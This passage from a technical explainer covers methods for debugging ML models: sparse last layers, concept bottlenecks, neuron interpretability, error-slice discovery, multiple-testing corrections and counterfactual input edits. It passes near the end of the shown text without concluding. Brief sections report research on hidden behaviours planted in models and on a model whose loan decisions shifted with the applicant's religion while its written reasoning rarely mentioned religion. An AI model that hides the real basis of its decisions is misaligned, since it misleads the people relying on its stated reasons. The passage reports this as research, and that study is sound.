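$$\beta=\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\frac{\max(|r|-\lambda\alpha,\;0)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, a feature with $r = 0.30$ gets a weight of 0.20, and a feature with $r = 0.05$ gets zero because 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.099. If $\alpha = 0$ instead, only the squared penalty remains and the weaker feature keeps a weight of 0.045, so the penalty would shrink the weights without shortening the list of features.

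Wong and colleagues solve the problem for 100 values of $\lambda$, from strong to weak regularisation, which produces a series of models called the regularisation path. Every weight starts at zero, and features enter the model as $\lambda$ falls, until it is nearly dense. The developer measures each model's accuracy on a validation set, a group of examples kept apart for making such choices, and picks one of the models. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest model whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, but someone who needs more accuracy can pick a later one. The order in which features enter also roughly indicates which matter most for a class. Computing the whole path for ImageNet took about six hours on one graphics processor.

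### Why a top-ten list can mislead

A developer might prefer to keep the original layer and read only its ten largest weights per class. Wong and colleagues tested how much of the model such a list captures by measuring accuracy with only the largest weights (ten per class for images and five for text), and again with only the remaining weights.

| Task | Layer | All features | Largest weights only | Remaining weights only |
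|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained network | Dense | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| | Sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |
| Ten kinds of scene | Dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

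On ImageNet, the dense layer loses nearly 16 points when limited to its top ten features, while the sparse layer loses about 2.5. On the film reviews, the dense layer does barely better than guessing with only its five largest weights, and almost as well as the full model without them. In a dense layer, many small weights can together outweigh or duplicate a few large ones, so a reader who studied those five features would learn almost nothing about how the model classifies reviews.

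The case for sparsity is weaker on the other two tasks. For the ten kinds of scene, the dense layer's top ten features were already enough, and making the layer sparse lowered accuracy by six points. In the adversarially trained network, even the sparse layer loses 14 points when cut to ten features, so a top-ten list would still leave out much of what the layer uses.

### Can people predict the shorter model?

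A deep feature has a number but no name, so people need a way to see what it responds to. For images, Wong and colleagues mainly used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial picture to make the feature's value as high as possible. For text, they used LIME, which estimates how much each part of one input contributed to an output. They averaged each word's scores over many sentences and displayed the highest-scoring words as a word cloud.

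The pictures for the class "quill" suggested that the sparse layer relied on a feather-like texture and the glass bottle behind the pen. For positive film reviews, the dense layer's feature with the second-largest weight responded to negative words, while the sparse layer's top features responded to positive ones.

It is easy to read too much into examples like these, so Wong and colleagues also ran an experiment on simulatability. They showed crowdworkers visualisations of five features that the network used for one ImageNet class, along with the features' weights, but didn't name the class. The crowdworkers then chose which of three photographs best matched the patterns. The right answer was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability for the hidden class.

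People did 1,000 of these tasks with each type of layer. They chose correctly in 63.0% of the tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, where guessing would give 33.3%. The sparse layer kept its advantage, 57.3% to 30.6%, when the right answer was a photograph of something else that the network scored highly. People were therefore predicting the model's behaviour to some extent, not just recognising an object from its parts.

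The 63% overstates what one person could do, because up to five people answered each question and the researchers took a majority vote weighted by confidence. The three photographs also came from well-separated ranges of the network's scores, which made the choice easier. The sparse layer used 39 features per class on average, so the five features people saw were about an eighth of the total, a much larger share than in the dense layer. The result shows that reading a handful of features is more useful when the model has few others, but not that each feature in a sparse layer is easier to read.

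### Using the shorter layer to find faults

#### A repair that reversed the bias

The clearest debugging result concerns two classifiers of toxic comments. Earlier researchers had found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of nationalities, religions and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, but they had needed comments labelled with the groups mentioned to find this. With a sparse layer, the problem was visible in the word clouds. Such words made up 27% of those shown for features that counted towards toxicity, compared with only 7.5% for the dense layer's top ten features.

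The second classifier, Debiased-BERT, was meant to remove this bias. Its word clouds no longer showed identity words as evidence of toxicity. But these words made up 43% of the clouds for features that counted against toxicity, which suggested that the training had reversed the bias. Wong and colleagues tested this by adding one word to toxic comments that the sparse model had caught. Adding "christianity" made the model label 74.4% of them as non-toxic.

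The original dense model accepted 62.2% of the same altered comments, so the sparse layer probably did not cause the fault. That figure is harder to interpret, because the researchers had chosen comments that the sparse model caught, and the dense model may have accepted some of them even without the extra word. In the three examples that Wong and colleagues print, the comments had toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52 before the change, just above the cut-off of 0.5, so a small drop was enough to get them accepted. Adding a neutral word such as "table" to the same comments would show how much of the effect comes from adding any word at all.

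In a similar test on film reviews, software found a word that supported the model's answer through one feature, then replaced it with a word that had the opposite effect on that feature. Changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the positive score from 0.73 to 0.34. These replacements changed the sparse model's answer 73.1% of the time and the dense model's 52.2%. The changed answers are evidence that the features people read in the sparse layer affect the model's decisions. They don't indicate a fault, because replacing "likable" with "irritating" should change the answer.

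#### Backgrounds that the network relies on

For photographs, Wong and colleagues asked people to name the patterns. They chose a feature the network used for two classes and showed the three photographs from each class that activated it most. Photographs from a single class have many things in common, and the second class helps rule most of them out. If a feature responds strongly to certain xylophones and ice lollies, the pattern is probably something both share, such as bright stripes.

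People found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. They also marked whether each pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. This is a rough way to find shortcuts, since surroundings can be legitimate evidence. The patterns included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers pasted a fence or water into photographs of other things, the sparse model changed its answer to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". The dense model sometimes did too. The researchers made these pictures by hand and give no overall success rate.

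#### Tracing an error to one feature

A linear last layer also makes it possible to divide the blame for an error. Suppose the network chose class $p$ when the right label was $l$. The contribution of feature $i$ to that mistake is

$$\gamma_i=(W_{p,i}-W_{l,i})\,f_i(x)$$

Suppose the wrong class wins by 0.7 points, and one feature has a value of 2 and weights of 0.6 for the wrong class and 0.1 for the right one. That feature adds (0.6 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.0 to the wrong class's lead, so without it the right class would lead by 0.3. In an adversarially trained network with a sparse layer, setting the single worst feature to zero corrected 26% of all errors, or 5,673 photographs.

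Wong and colleagues then asked whether people could see what had triggered the feature. Crowdworkers looked at 1,330 of these photographs, each with two visualisations. One showed the feature that most favoured the right class, and the other showed either the feature behind the error or a random feature. The workers knew neither label. They said the feature behind the error matched the photograph in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for random features. They also said the feature behind the error was a better match than the right class's feature in 60.1% of cases.

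Many of these errors therefore had a cause that people could see. One feature responded to red tips, which the network associated with maracas. Wong and colleagues suggest adding training pictures of maracas without red tips, but they did not test whether this would fix the errors. Removing any single feature would not correct the remaining 74% of errors, so a developer would have to consider several features together.

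### Limits of a sparse last layer

The sparse model differs slightly from the dense one. If the team uses the sparse model in the product, they lose about two points of accuracy on ImageNet but can see exactly how the model combines its features. If they keep the dense model in the product, the sparse one is only a stand-in for studying it, and they need to test every finding again on the dense model, as Wong and colleagues did with "christianity".

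The experiments on predicting the model and explaining errors also used adversarially trained networks. Developers train these on pictures with small distortions designed to cause mistakes. Visualisations of their features tend to look more like recognisable objects than those from ordinary networks, which are often hard to make sense of. But the adversarially trained network was much less accurate, scoring 61.2% on ImageNet against 74.0% for the ordinary one, and the sparse version used in these experiments scored 57.7%. A team that wants the more accurate network can't assume that people would understand its features equally well. The work on backgrounds is better evidence for such a team because it used an ordinary network and real photographs.

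A readable last layer leaves the rest of the network unexplained. A developer may see that a feature named "feather" counts towards "quill" without knowing which patterns of pixels activate that feature. The name is also someone's interpretation, and a wrong name makes even a short list of features misleading.

### Choosing the concepts in advance

Concept bottleneck models, the kind that CB-SLICE uses to group errors, avoid naming features afterwards by choosing the names first. The concept extractor $\phi$ scores an input $x$ on concepts such as "webbed feet", and a simple second part $h$, usually a sparse linear layer, turns the scores into a label:

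$$\hat y=h(\phi(x))$$

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes several ways for developers to get the concepts. People can label every training picture for every concept, which is expensive. An image-and-text model such as CLIP can instead score pictures against a list of phrases. The model being trained can also find its own concepts, which people see as typical patches from training pictures. The last two ways need less labelling, but an expert may find that some of the listed concepts are irrelevant, such as the beach behind a bird.

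An expert can also correct a concept in a single case. If the model overlooks a lesion on a scan, a radiologist can mark it as present, and the diagnosis may change from benign to malignant. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such corrections significantly improved a model's assessments of knee arthritis from X-rays. It adds that a list of concepts made for one task is hard to transfer to another task, and sometimes even to another dataset. Enouen and Galhotra point out that a correction repairs only one prediction, so a model that learned the wrong reasoning will repeat the error on the next scan.

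#### Concepts that carry hidden information

The main objection to concept bottleneck models is leakage, which means that a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose a model must tell water birds from land birds and has no concept for the background. Its score for "webbed feet" is 0.90 for ducks on water and 0.80 for the same ducks on grass. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the last layer can use the difference to tell water from grass. If developers train both parts of the model together to predict the label, training tends to strengthen any such difference that improves the predictions. The developers see a sensible weight on "webbed feet" and have no reason to suspect a shortcut.

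Rounding every score to yes or no would remove this signal, but it would also remove useful distinctions, such as between a long beak and a very long one. Rounding wouldn't help if the extractor had learned to give "webbed feet" a high score whenever a picture contained water. A developer can check for both problems by changing a picture's background and seeing whether the scores for the bird's body change.

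Leakage also limits what an expert can achieve by deleting a concept. Enouen and Galhotra note that the remaining concepts may still carry part of the deleted one's signal, so they retrain the model after deleting a concept.

A bottleneck is therefore a good choice when experts already agree on the relevant concepts and can check that the scores mean what their names suggest. A sparse layer added to an existing network needs no list of concepts and can reveal a feature that nobody would have thought to list, such as the chain-link fence.

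### Are single neurons readable?

The deep features that Wong and colleagues tried to name are the outputs of single neurons, a network's small units of calculation. For several years, many researchers thought neurons were the wrong thing to read because one neuron could respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition: a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, second models that re-express a network's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Someone who reads those features is again studying a substitute for the original model.

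Work from 2026 suggests that more neurons are interpretable than earlier research found. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

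The essay's image results are more relevant to sparse decision layers. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, had seemed readable. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If other image networks behave the same way, developers may not need adversarial training to get readable features. Cammarata calls the essay a "working hypothesis", and the 90% figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which Cammarata counts as one job that grew but a stricter reader would count as several.

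Part of the disagreement comes from how people name neurons. They usually look at the inputs that activate a neuron, as Wong and colleagues did. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look instead at what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active in texts about password cracking and in texts about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activated the neuron didn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

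This measure differs from Cammarata's because a neuron that adds different concepts in different contexts would pass it. The measure is still useful for debugging, since a developer usually wants to know what a neuron did to a particular output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

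In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, so a description such as "boats" would pass even if the neuron responded only to the *Titanic*. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

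#### Too many neurons to read

Even if each neuron is readable, an explanation is long when thousands of them contribute to every output. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), and the largest needed about 286,000. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

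Explaining a narrower behavior can take far fewer components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. That is still five times the number of features used for one ImageNet class in a sparse layer.

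The evidence does not favour neurons in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, which are combinations of neurons that capture the main ways their activity varies. A developer should therefore check each network before relying on its neurons for explanations.

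A neuron's name also needs testing against new cases. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data include male doctors but no female doctors or other men. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. "Responds to doctors" and "responds to men" fit the data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from a profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male nurses would show which name fits better. The same problem arises if a bird classifier has a feature named "sky" and every sky in its training pictures is blue. A photograph of a bird against a blue wall would help show whether the feature detects sky or the colour blue.

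## Turning a group of failures into a true description

A developer's name for a group of errors needs the same testing as the name of a neuron. If a model misses twenty giraffes that all stand near trees, "giraffes near trees" accurately describes those twenty photographs. But the hypothesis "the model misses giraffes near trees" is about every photograph of a giraffe near trees, including those where the model found the giraffe, which a page of errors doesn't show.

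### How often people get it right

Johnson and colleagues measured how often such hypotheses are true. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and picked five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four groups of images from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of errors, which gave 60 candidate slices.

Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 candidate slices, four from each source, without knowing which source a slice came from. They saw 20 images per slice, with red borders around those where the model had missed the object. For each slice, they described one group on which they thought the model underperformed, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write. Three students saw each slice, and the study produced 180 hypotheses in total.

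To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the 80 closest and kept up to 40 that fitted the description, without knowing which source the hypothesis came from or how well the model had done on the images. They found at least 15 fitting images for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the same object. They also repeated the check in two other ways.

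| Source of the slice | Correct in the main check | Correct when compared with all photographs of the object | Correct with a different image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In the main check, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Reading random errors still led to a true description about a third of the time. About a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino, the best of the three sources, were wrong.

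The percentages depend heavily on how researchers search for matching images. CLIP tends to favour clear, unobstructed views. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 typical photographs but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. The main check therefore compares one CLIP selection with another. An alternative search, which ranked images by how much better they matched the full description than the object's name alone, returned harder pictures, so more hypotheses passed. Domino did best every time, and that ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

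Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the model's true accuracy on a slice is 50%, the accuracy measured on 15 images will typically be off by about 13 points, enough to put many hypotheses on the wrong side of a 20-point threshold. The significance tests also treated every hypothesis as independent, although each student wrote 12.

Descriptions written by software seem to do worse. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) reports a similar check on captions that two versions of Domino produced for an image classifier. Of these captions, 61.6% from one version and 33.3% from the other were nonsensical. On new images that matched the sensible captions, the classifier failed about as often as it did on ordinary photographs. The two studies used different models and standards, but the contrast suggests that the students added something by looking at the images themselves.

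### Why a coherent group can mislead

The students found slices from the two algorithms easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions of the slices fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with about 9 for random errors. Researchers had often taken this kind of coherence as a sign that a slice discovery algorithm works.

Johnson and colleagues found almost no connection between coherence and correctness. For slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of images that fitted the description had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices.

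This can happen because the algorithms select images partly based on whether the model got them wrong. The stop-sign detector is no less accurate than usual under cloudy skies, but it misses 30 of the 100 cloudy photographs. An algorithm that looks for groups with many errors could return 20 of those misses. Every image would fit the description "cloudy sky", and the model's accuracy on the group would be zero. A group that also includes correct answers can mislead in the same way if it contains most of the errors that fit a description but few of the correct answers that do.

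Coherence is still useful, because an incoherent group gives a developer nothing to test. It just can't replace the test.

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, the model chose John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten specialists in the user study suspected that the model was easily distracted by other items of the right type, such as a second person or a second number. The errors seemed to support this suspicion, since the model had chosen a wrong item of the right type in 192 cases, or 5.7% of its errors.

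Including the correct answers showed that passages with possible distractors were hardly any harder for the model. It got 80% of questions exactly right when the answer was a name, date or similar item, and 79% when the passage also contained other items of the same type. The specialists who checked this rejected or revised their hypothesis.

#### The same images, different descriptions

People who look at the same group may disagree about what it shows. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, all three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. This measure was generous, because it counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. One slice the students agreed on showed broccoli on pizza.

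People can also use the same name for different groups of errors. Wu and colleagues asked their ten specialists to reproduce an error category from a published paper, "imprecise answer boundaries", meaning that the model had selected slightly too many or too few words. The specialists were confident that they had matched the paper's meaning, giving their versions 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One specialist allowed up to two extra or missing words at each end, while another required a certain amount of overlap with the right answer. If a team's reported share of these errors rose from 14% to 45% only because the definition had changed, the team could wrongly believe that the model had got much worse.

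### Checking a hypothesis

A developer can avoid most of these mistakes by checking a description in the following order.

1. Write the hypothesis down, with rules for borderline cases and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Gather examples that fit the description, chosen without regard to whether the model got them right.
3. Look for counterexamples, both correct answers that fit the description and errors that don't.
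4. Measure the performance gap on a holdout set, with its margin of error.
5. If the result leads to a new description, test that one on examples that played no part in writing it.

The rules for borderline cases can be short. For one student's hypothesis, "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", the researchers' guide required at least one person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. They took these rules from the images the student had marked as fitting. A phrase such as "far away from the camera" needs a rule too, perhaps a maximum height for the sign in pixels. Lee and colleagues similarly say that explanations of a model's inner workings need clear criteria for success or failure before a developer can rely on them for debugging.

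Gathering examples is usually the slow part. A keyword search is quick but misses many relevant examples. When Yang and colleagues searched a set of hotel comments for the word "location", they found only 6% of the comments about location. They then read 30% of the relevant comments and wrote a longer pattern with phrases such as "far from" and "close to". This pattern found 65%.

Their own tool, SemSlicer, has a language model label the data without seeing whether the model under test was right, so it avoids the selection that makes slice discovery misleading. With its most accurate automatic settings, labelling 6,000 online comments for one property cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. The labels had an average F1 score of only 0.72 across 26 known slices, but they were good enough to find all seven slices on which the tested models were significantly weak,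 with one false alarm. Labelling mistakes matter more when a slice is rare, because wrongly matching even a small share of a large dataset can produce more false members than real ones.

When developers first look at the matching examples, they often realize that they meant something else. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained "he" or "she", but wanted texts about an imbalance of power between men and women. Revising the description at this stage does little harm, as long as the holdout set is still unused.

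Most tools for checking hypotheses look for more examples like those that suggested the idea. Johnson and colleagues propose tools that look for counterexamples instead, to stop people from seeing only what they expect. For the snow hypothesis, the developer would look for snowy photographs where the detector found the sign. Perhaps the snow in those photographs is on the ground, and the detector fails only when snow covers the sign. Missed signs on the same roads in summer would also be useful, because they might mean the detector has trouble with country roads, where more of the snowy photographs were taken.

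When a property comes in degrees, a developer can also use the trend test from GH-ESD. For example, if covering a sign makes a detector more likely to miss it, the detector should miss signs that are 80% covered more often than signs that are 20% covered. Zhang and colleagues chose this test because a group's high error rate may also come from examples that the software matched to the description by mistake.

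### Choosing among many patterns

False alarms add up over many tests, so Slice Finder limits them. If a developer tests 41 properties at the usual 5% level and none is related to the model's errors, about two will still look significant on average (41 × 0.05). The developer will then see "significant" patterns with plausible names and may not think about the 39 or so properties that were not significant.

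The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 41 properties would need a p-value of about 0.0012 or less. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real pattern. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real patterns.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, is less strict. It limits the average share of false findings among those reported, known as the false discovery rate. The developer sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, picks a limit $q$ such as 0.10, and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

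$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

The procedure ranks the patterns from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last one whose p-value is below its limit, and keeps every pattern up to that rank. With ten patterns and $q = 0.10$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.011, 0.034 and 0.038 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure keeps the first four. The pattern at 0.034 stays even though it is above its own limit of 0.03, because 0.038 is below the next limit of 0.04. Bonferroni at the 5% level would keep only the pattern with a p-value of 0.002.

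Neither method can correct for tests that nobody recorded. If a developer browses a hundred groups, writes down the three most striking ones and tests those on the same data, dividing the significance threshold by three is far too lenient. A fresh holdout set solves this, because the correction then has to cover only the hypotheses tested on it.

### An audit with decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine a correction of this kind with a holdout check in a procedure called JANUS. Their main example has 160 questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. For each question, the model must find a renewal code in a document with tables of staff, projects and codes. Some questions need one lookup, from a project to its code. Others need three, from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, and then to the code.

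The model got 102 of the questions right. Its error rate was 65% on questions with the long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the rest, a difference of 57.5 percentage points. In several of the errors, it stopped partway and gave the vendor's identifier as the answer. JANUS compares a slice with the data outside it instead of with all the data, so its differences are a little larger than performance gaps. For stop signs in snow, the difference would be 43 points instead of 37.

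The audit goes as follows.

1. Fix a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors. Here there were ten: five basic ones, such as "long chain" and "needed rows near the end of the table", and five combinations.
2. Split the questions at random into 80 for discovery and 80 for the holdout set.
3. Measure the difference in error rates for each property on the discovery questions.
4. Make decoys. To make one, the software takes a property and shuffles its yes and no labels among the questions. The number of yes labels stays the same, but any connection with the errors is now accidental. This audit used 200 decoys.
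5. Choose a threshold for the size of the difference that few decoys reach, and keep the properties that reach it.
6. Test the kept properties on the holdout questions.

To choose the threshold $\tau$, JANUS estimates what share of the kept properties are there by chance:

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau)=\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,\,R(\tau))}$$

$L$ is the number of real properties, $K$ is the number of decoys, and $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ are the numbers of each that reach the threshold. Six of the ten real properties reached it in this audit. If 8 of the 200 decoys, or 4%, had also reached it, then about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 of ten properties unrelated to the errors would pass on average. The estimated share of false findings would be 0.4 ÷ 6, or about 7%. The limit was 10%, which allows up to 12 decoys to pass. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that stays within the limit.

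To pass, a property must show a difference of at least 10 points on the holdout questions, in the same direction as on the discovery questions, with enough questions on each side. All six properties passed. The difference for long chains was 67 points on the discovery questions and 48 on the holdout questions.

Five of the six findings involved long chains, alone or combined with something else, so a developer should treat them as one problem. The sixth was a lower error rate, 22.5% against 50%, when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables. Recovering the long chains was an easy test, because the researchers had deliberately added that difficulty and it was very large.

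#### What a null result means

Repantis and colleagues also ran JANUS on samples from two public benchmarks. MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has questions about long documents. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2. JANUS tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, including question length and subject area, and none passed the discovery step.

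A SliceLine search of the same results did find candidate groups. One group of LongBench v2 questions, defined by three conditions, had an error rate of 93%. A developer could easily have spent a week investigating it, but the search didn't use a holdout set, so the high error rate could be a chance result of searching through many groups.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, error rates on the discovery questions differed by at least 10 points for 20 of 34 properties. Only one of the 20, being about a document dense with names and similar phrases, had a p-value below 0.05 by itself. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the others, but the difference shrank to 5 points on the holdout questions.

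The samples were too small to detect most real patterns, so the null results don't show that the model's errors are random. The researchers simulated audits of the same sizes, each with one real pattern, and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

| Size of the audit | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 questions, 10 properties | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | about 37 points |
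| 150 questions, 7 properties | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | about 37 points |
| 115 questions, 41 properties | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | about 46 points |

A 15-point difference would matter in most products, and an audit of this size would miss it at least nine times out of ten. For the holdout step alone, a developer can estimate the number of examples needed:

$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{(\delta-c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

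Here $\delta$ is the true difference, $c$ is the smallest difference the rule accepts, $p_0$ is the error rate outside the slice and $\pi$ is the share of examples inside it. For an 80% chance of passing, $z$ is 0.84. With $c = 0.10$, an error rate of 40% outside the slice and half the examples inside it, confirming a 20-point difference takes about 68 holdout examples, and confirming a 15-point difference takes about 276. If only 15% of the examples are in the slice, even the 20-point difference takes about 133. The discovery step needs additional, separate examples. When the true difference is exactly 10 points, the chance of passing stays near one half regardless of the number of examples.

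#### Decoys compared with the standard method

The decoys had no advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg. To get p-values for that method, the researchers calculated how often randomly reassigning a property's labels would give a difference at least as large as the real one. With $q = 0.10$ and the same holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six patterns in the main audit and none on the benchmarks.

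Benjamini–Hochberg also raised fewer false alarms than JANUS. The researchers shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, and repeated the audits 50,000 times. JANUS reported at least one false pattern in 3.3% of the main audits, 2.6% of those on MuSiQue and 8.5% of those on LongBench v2. For Benjamini–Hochberg, the figures were 1.4%, 1.6% and 1.4%.

Having too few decoys explains much of this. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, if none of the properties matters, the largest of the 141 differences will belong to a real property about 29% of the time (41/141). When that happens, no decoy reaches that value, so the estimated share of false findings is zero and the property goes through to the holdout check. In the simulations, at least one property reached the holdout check 23% of the time. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the rate of confirmed false patterns on LongBench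 v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%, still above the rate for the standard method.

For a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, a developer should therefore use Benjamini–Hochberg with a holdout check. On LongBench v2, the holdout check reduced JANUS's false alarms from 23% to 8.5% and those of Benjamini–Hochberg from 4.6% to 1.4%.

### Changing the input

Even a confirmed gap shows only that errors and a property occur together. Photographs with snow also tend to have dim light and empty roads, and any of these could cause the detector's errors. To find out whether the snow matters, a developer can change only the snow and see whether the output changes. Wong and colleagues ran this kind of test on text by adding "christianity" to toxic comments.

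*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale for language models that make yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. Another language model reads 30 of the inputs and proposes properties that might affect the decision. For each property, it then writes two versions of many inputs, one with the property and one without. The tests use 766 to 2,500 inputs per property, so the examples that suggested a property are a small fraction of those used to test it.

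Most pairs get the same decision twice and reveal nothing about the property's effect. The analysis, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs where the decision changes. If $b$ applications succeed only with the property and $c$ succeed only without it, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 60 loans are approved only with an added sentence and 30 only without it, so the sentence raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points. If it had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. The statistic is (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10, and chance alone would produce a value that high less than 0.2% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of properties tested.

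In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. Religion appeared as a factor in the model's written reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, so asking the model for its reasons would usually not have revealed the effect. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3 to 4 points. A person still has to judge whether such an effect is a fault.

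To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or reject certain applicants without saying so. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time.

#### When the edit changes too much

An edit tests a property fairly only if it changes nothing else that matters, which is hard to achieve. A quality check in Arcuschin and colleagues' method discarded 42% of the proposed properties because the edited versions also differed in other ways, and some flawed edits probably passed the check.

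Some side effects of editing cancel out if the developer compares two edited versions. *RATE* (2024), a paper on the models that score chatbots' answers, gives the example of asking GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a text. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos too. If the rewritten text scores higher than the original, the cause could be the new sentiment or the better spelling. Comparing two rewritten texts, one positive and one negative, removes the problem because GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both. This works only if the side effect is equally likely in both directions. For stop signs, a developer could use software to add snow to a photograph, remove the snow again from a copy, and compare the two images, so that both carry traces of editing.

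Editing only the failures can also mislead a developer, because any change to an input may turn a borderline error into a correct answer. The developer should therefore make a control edit of similar size, such as adding leaves instead of snow, and also edit some inputs that the model got right.

#### When the two tests disagree

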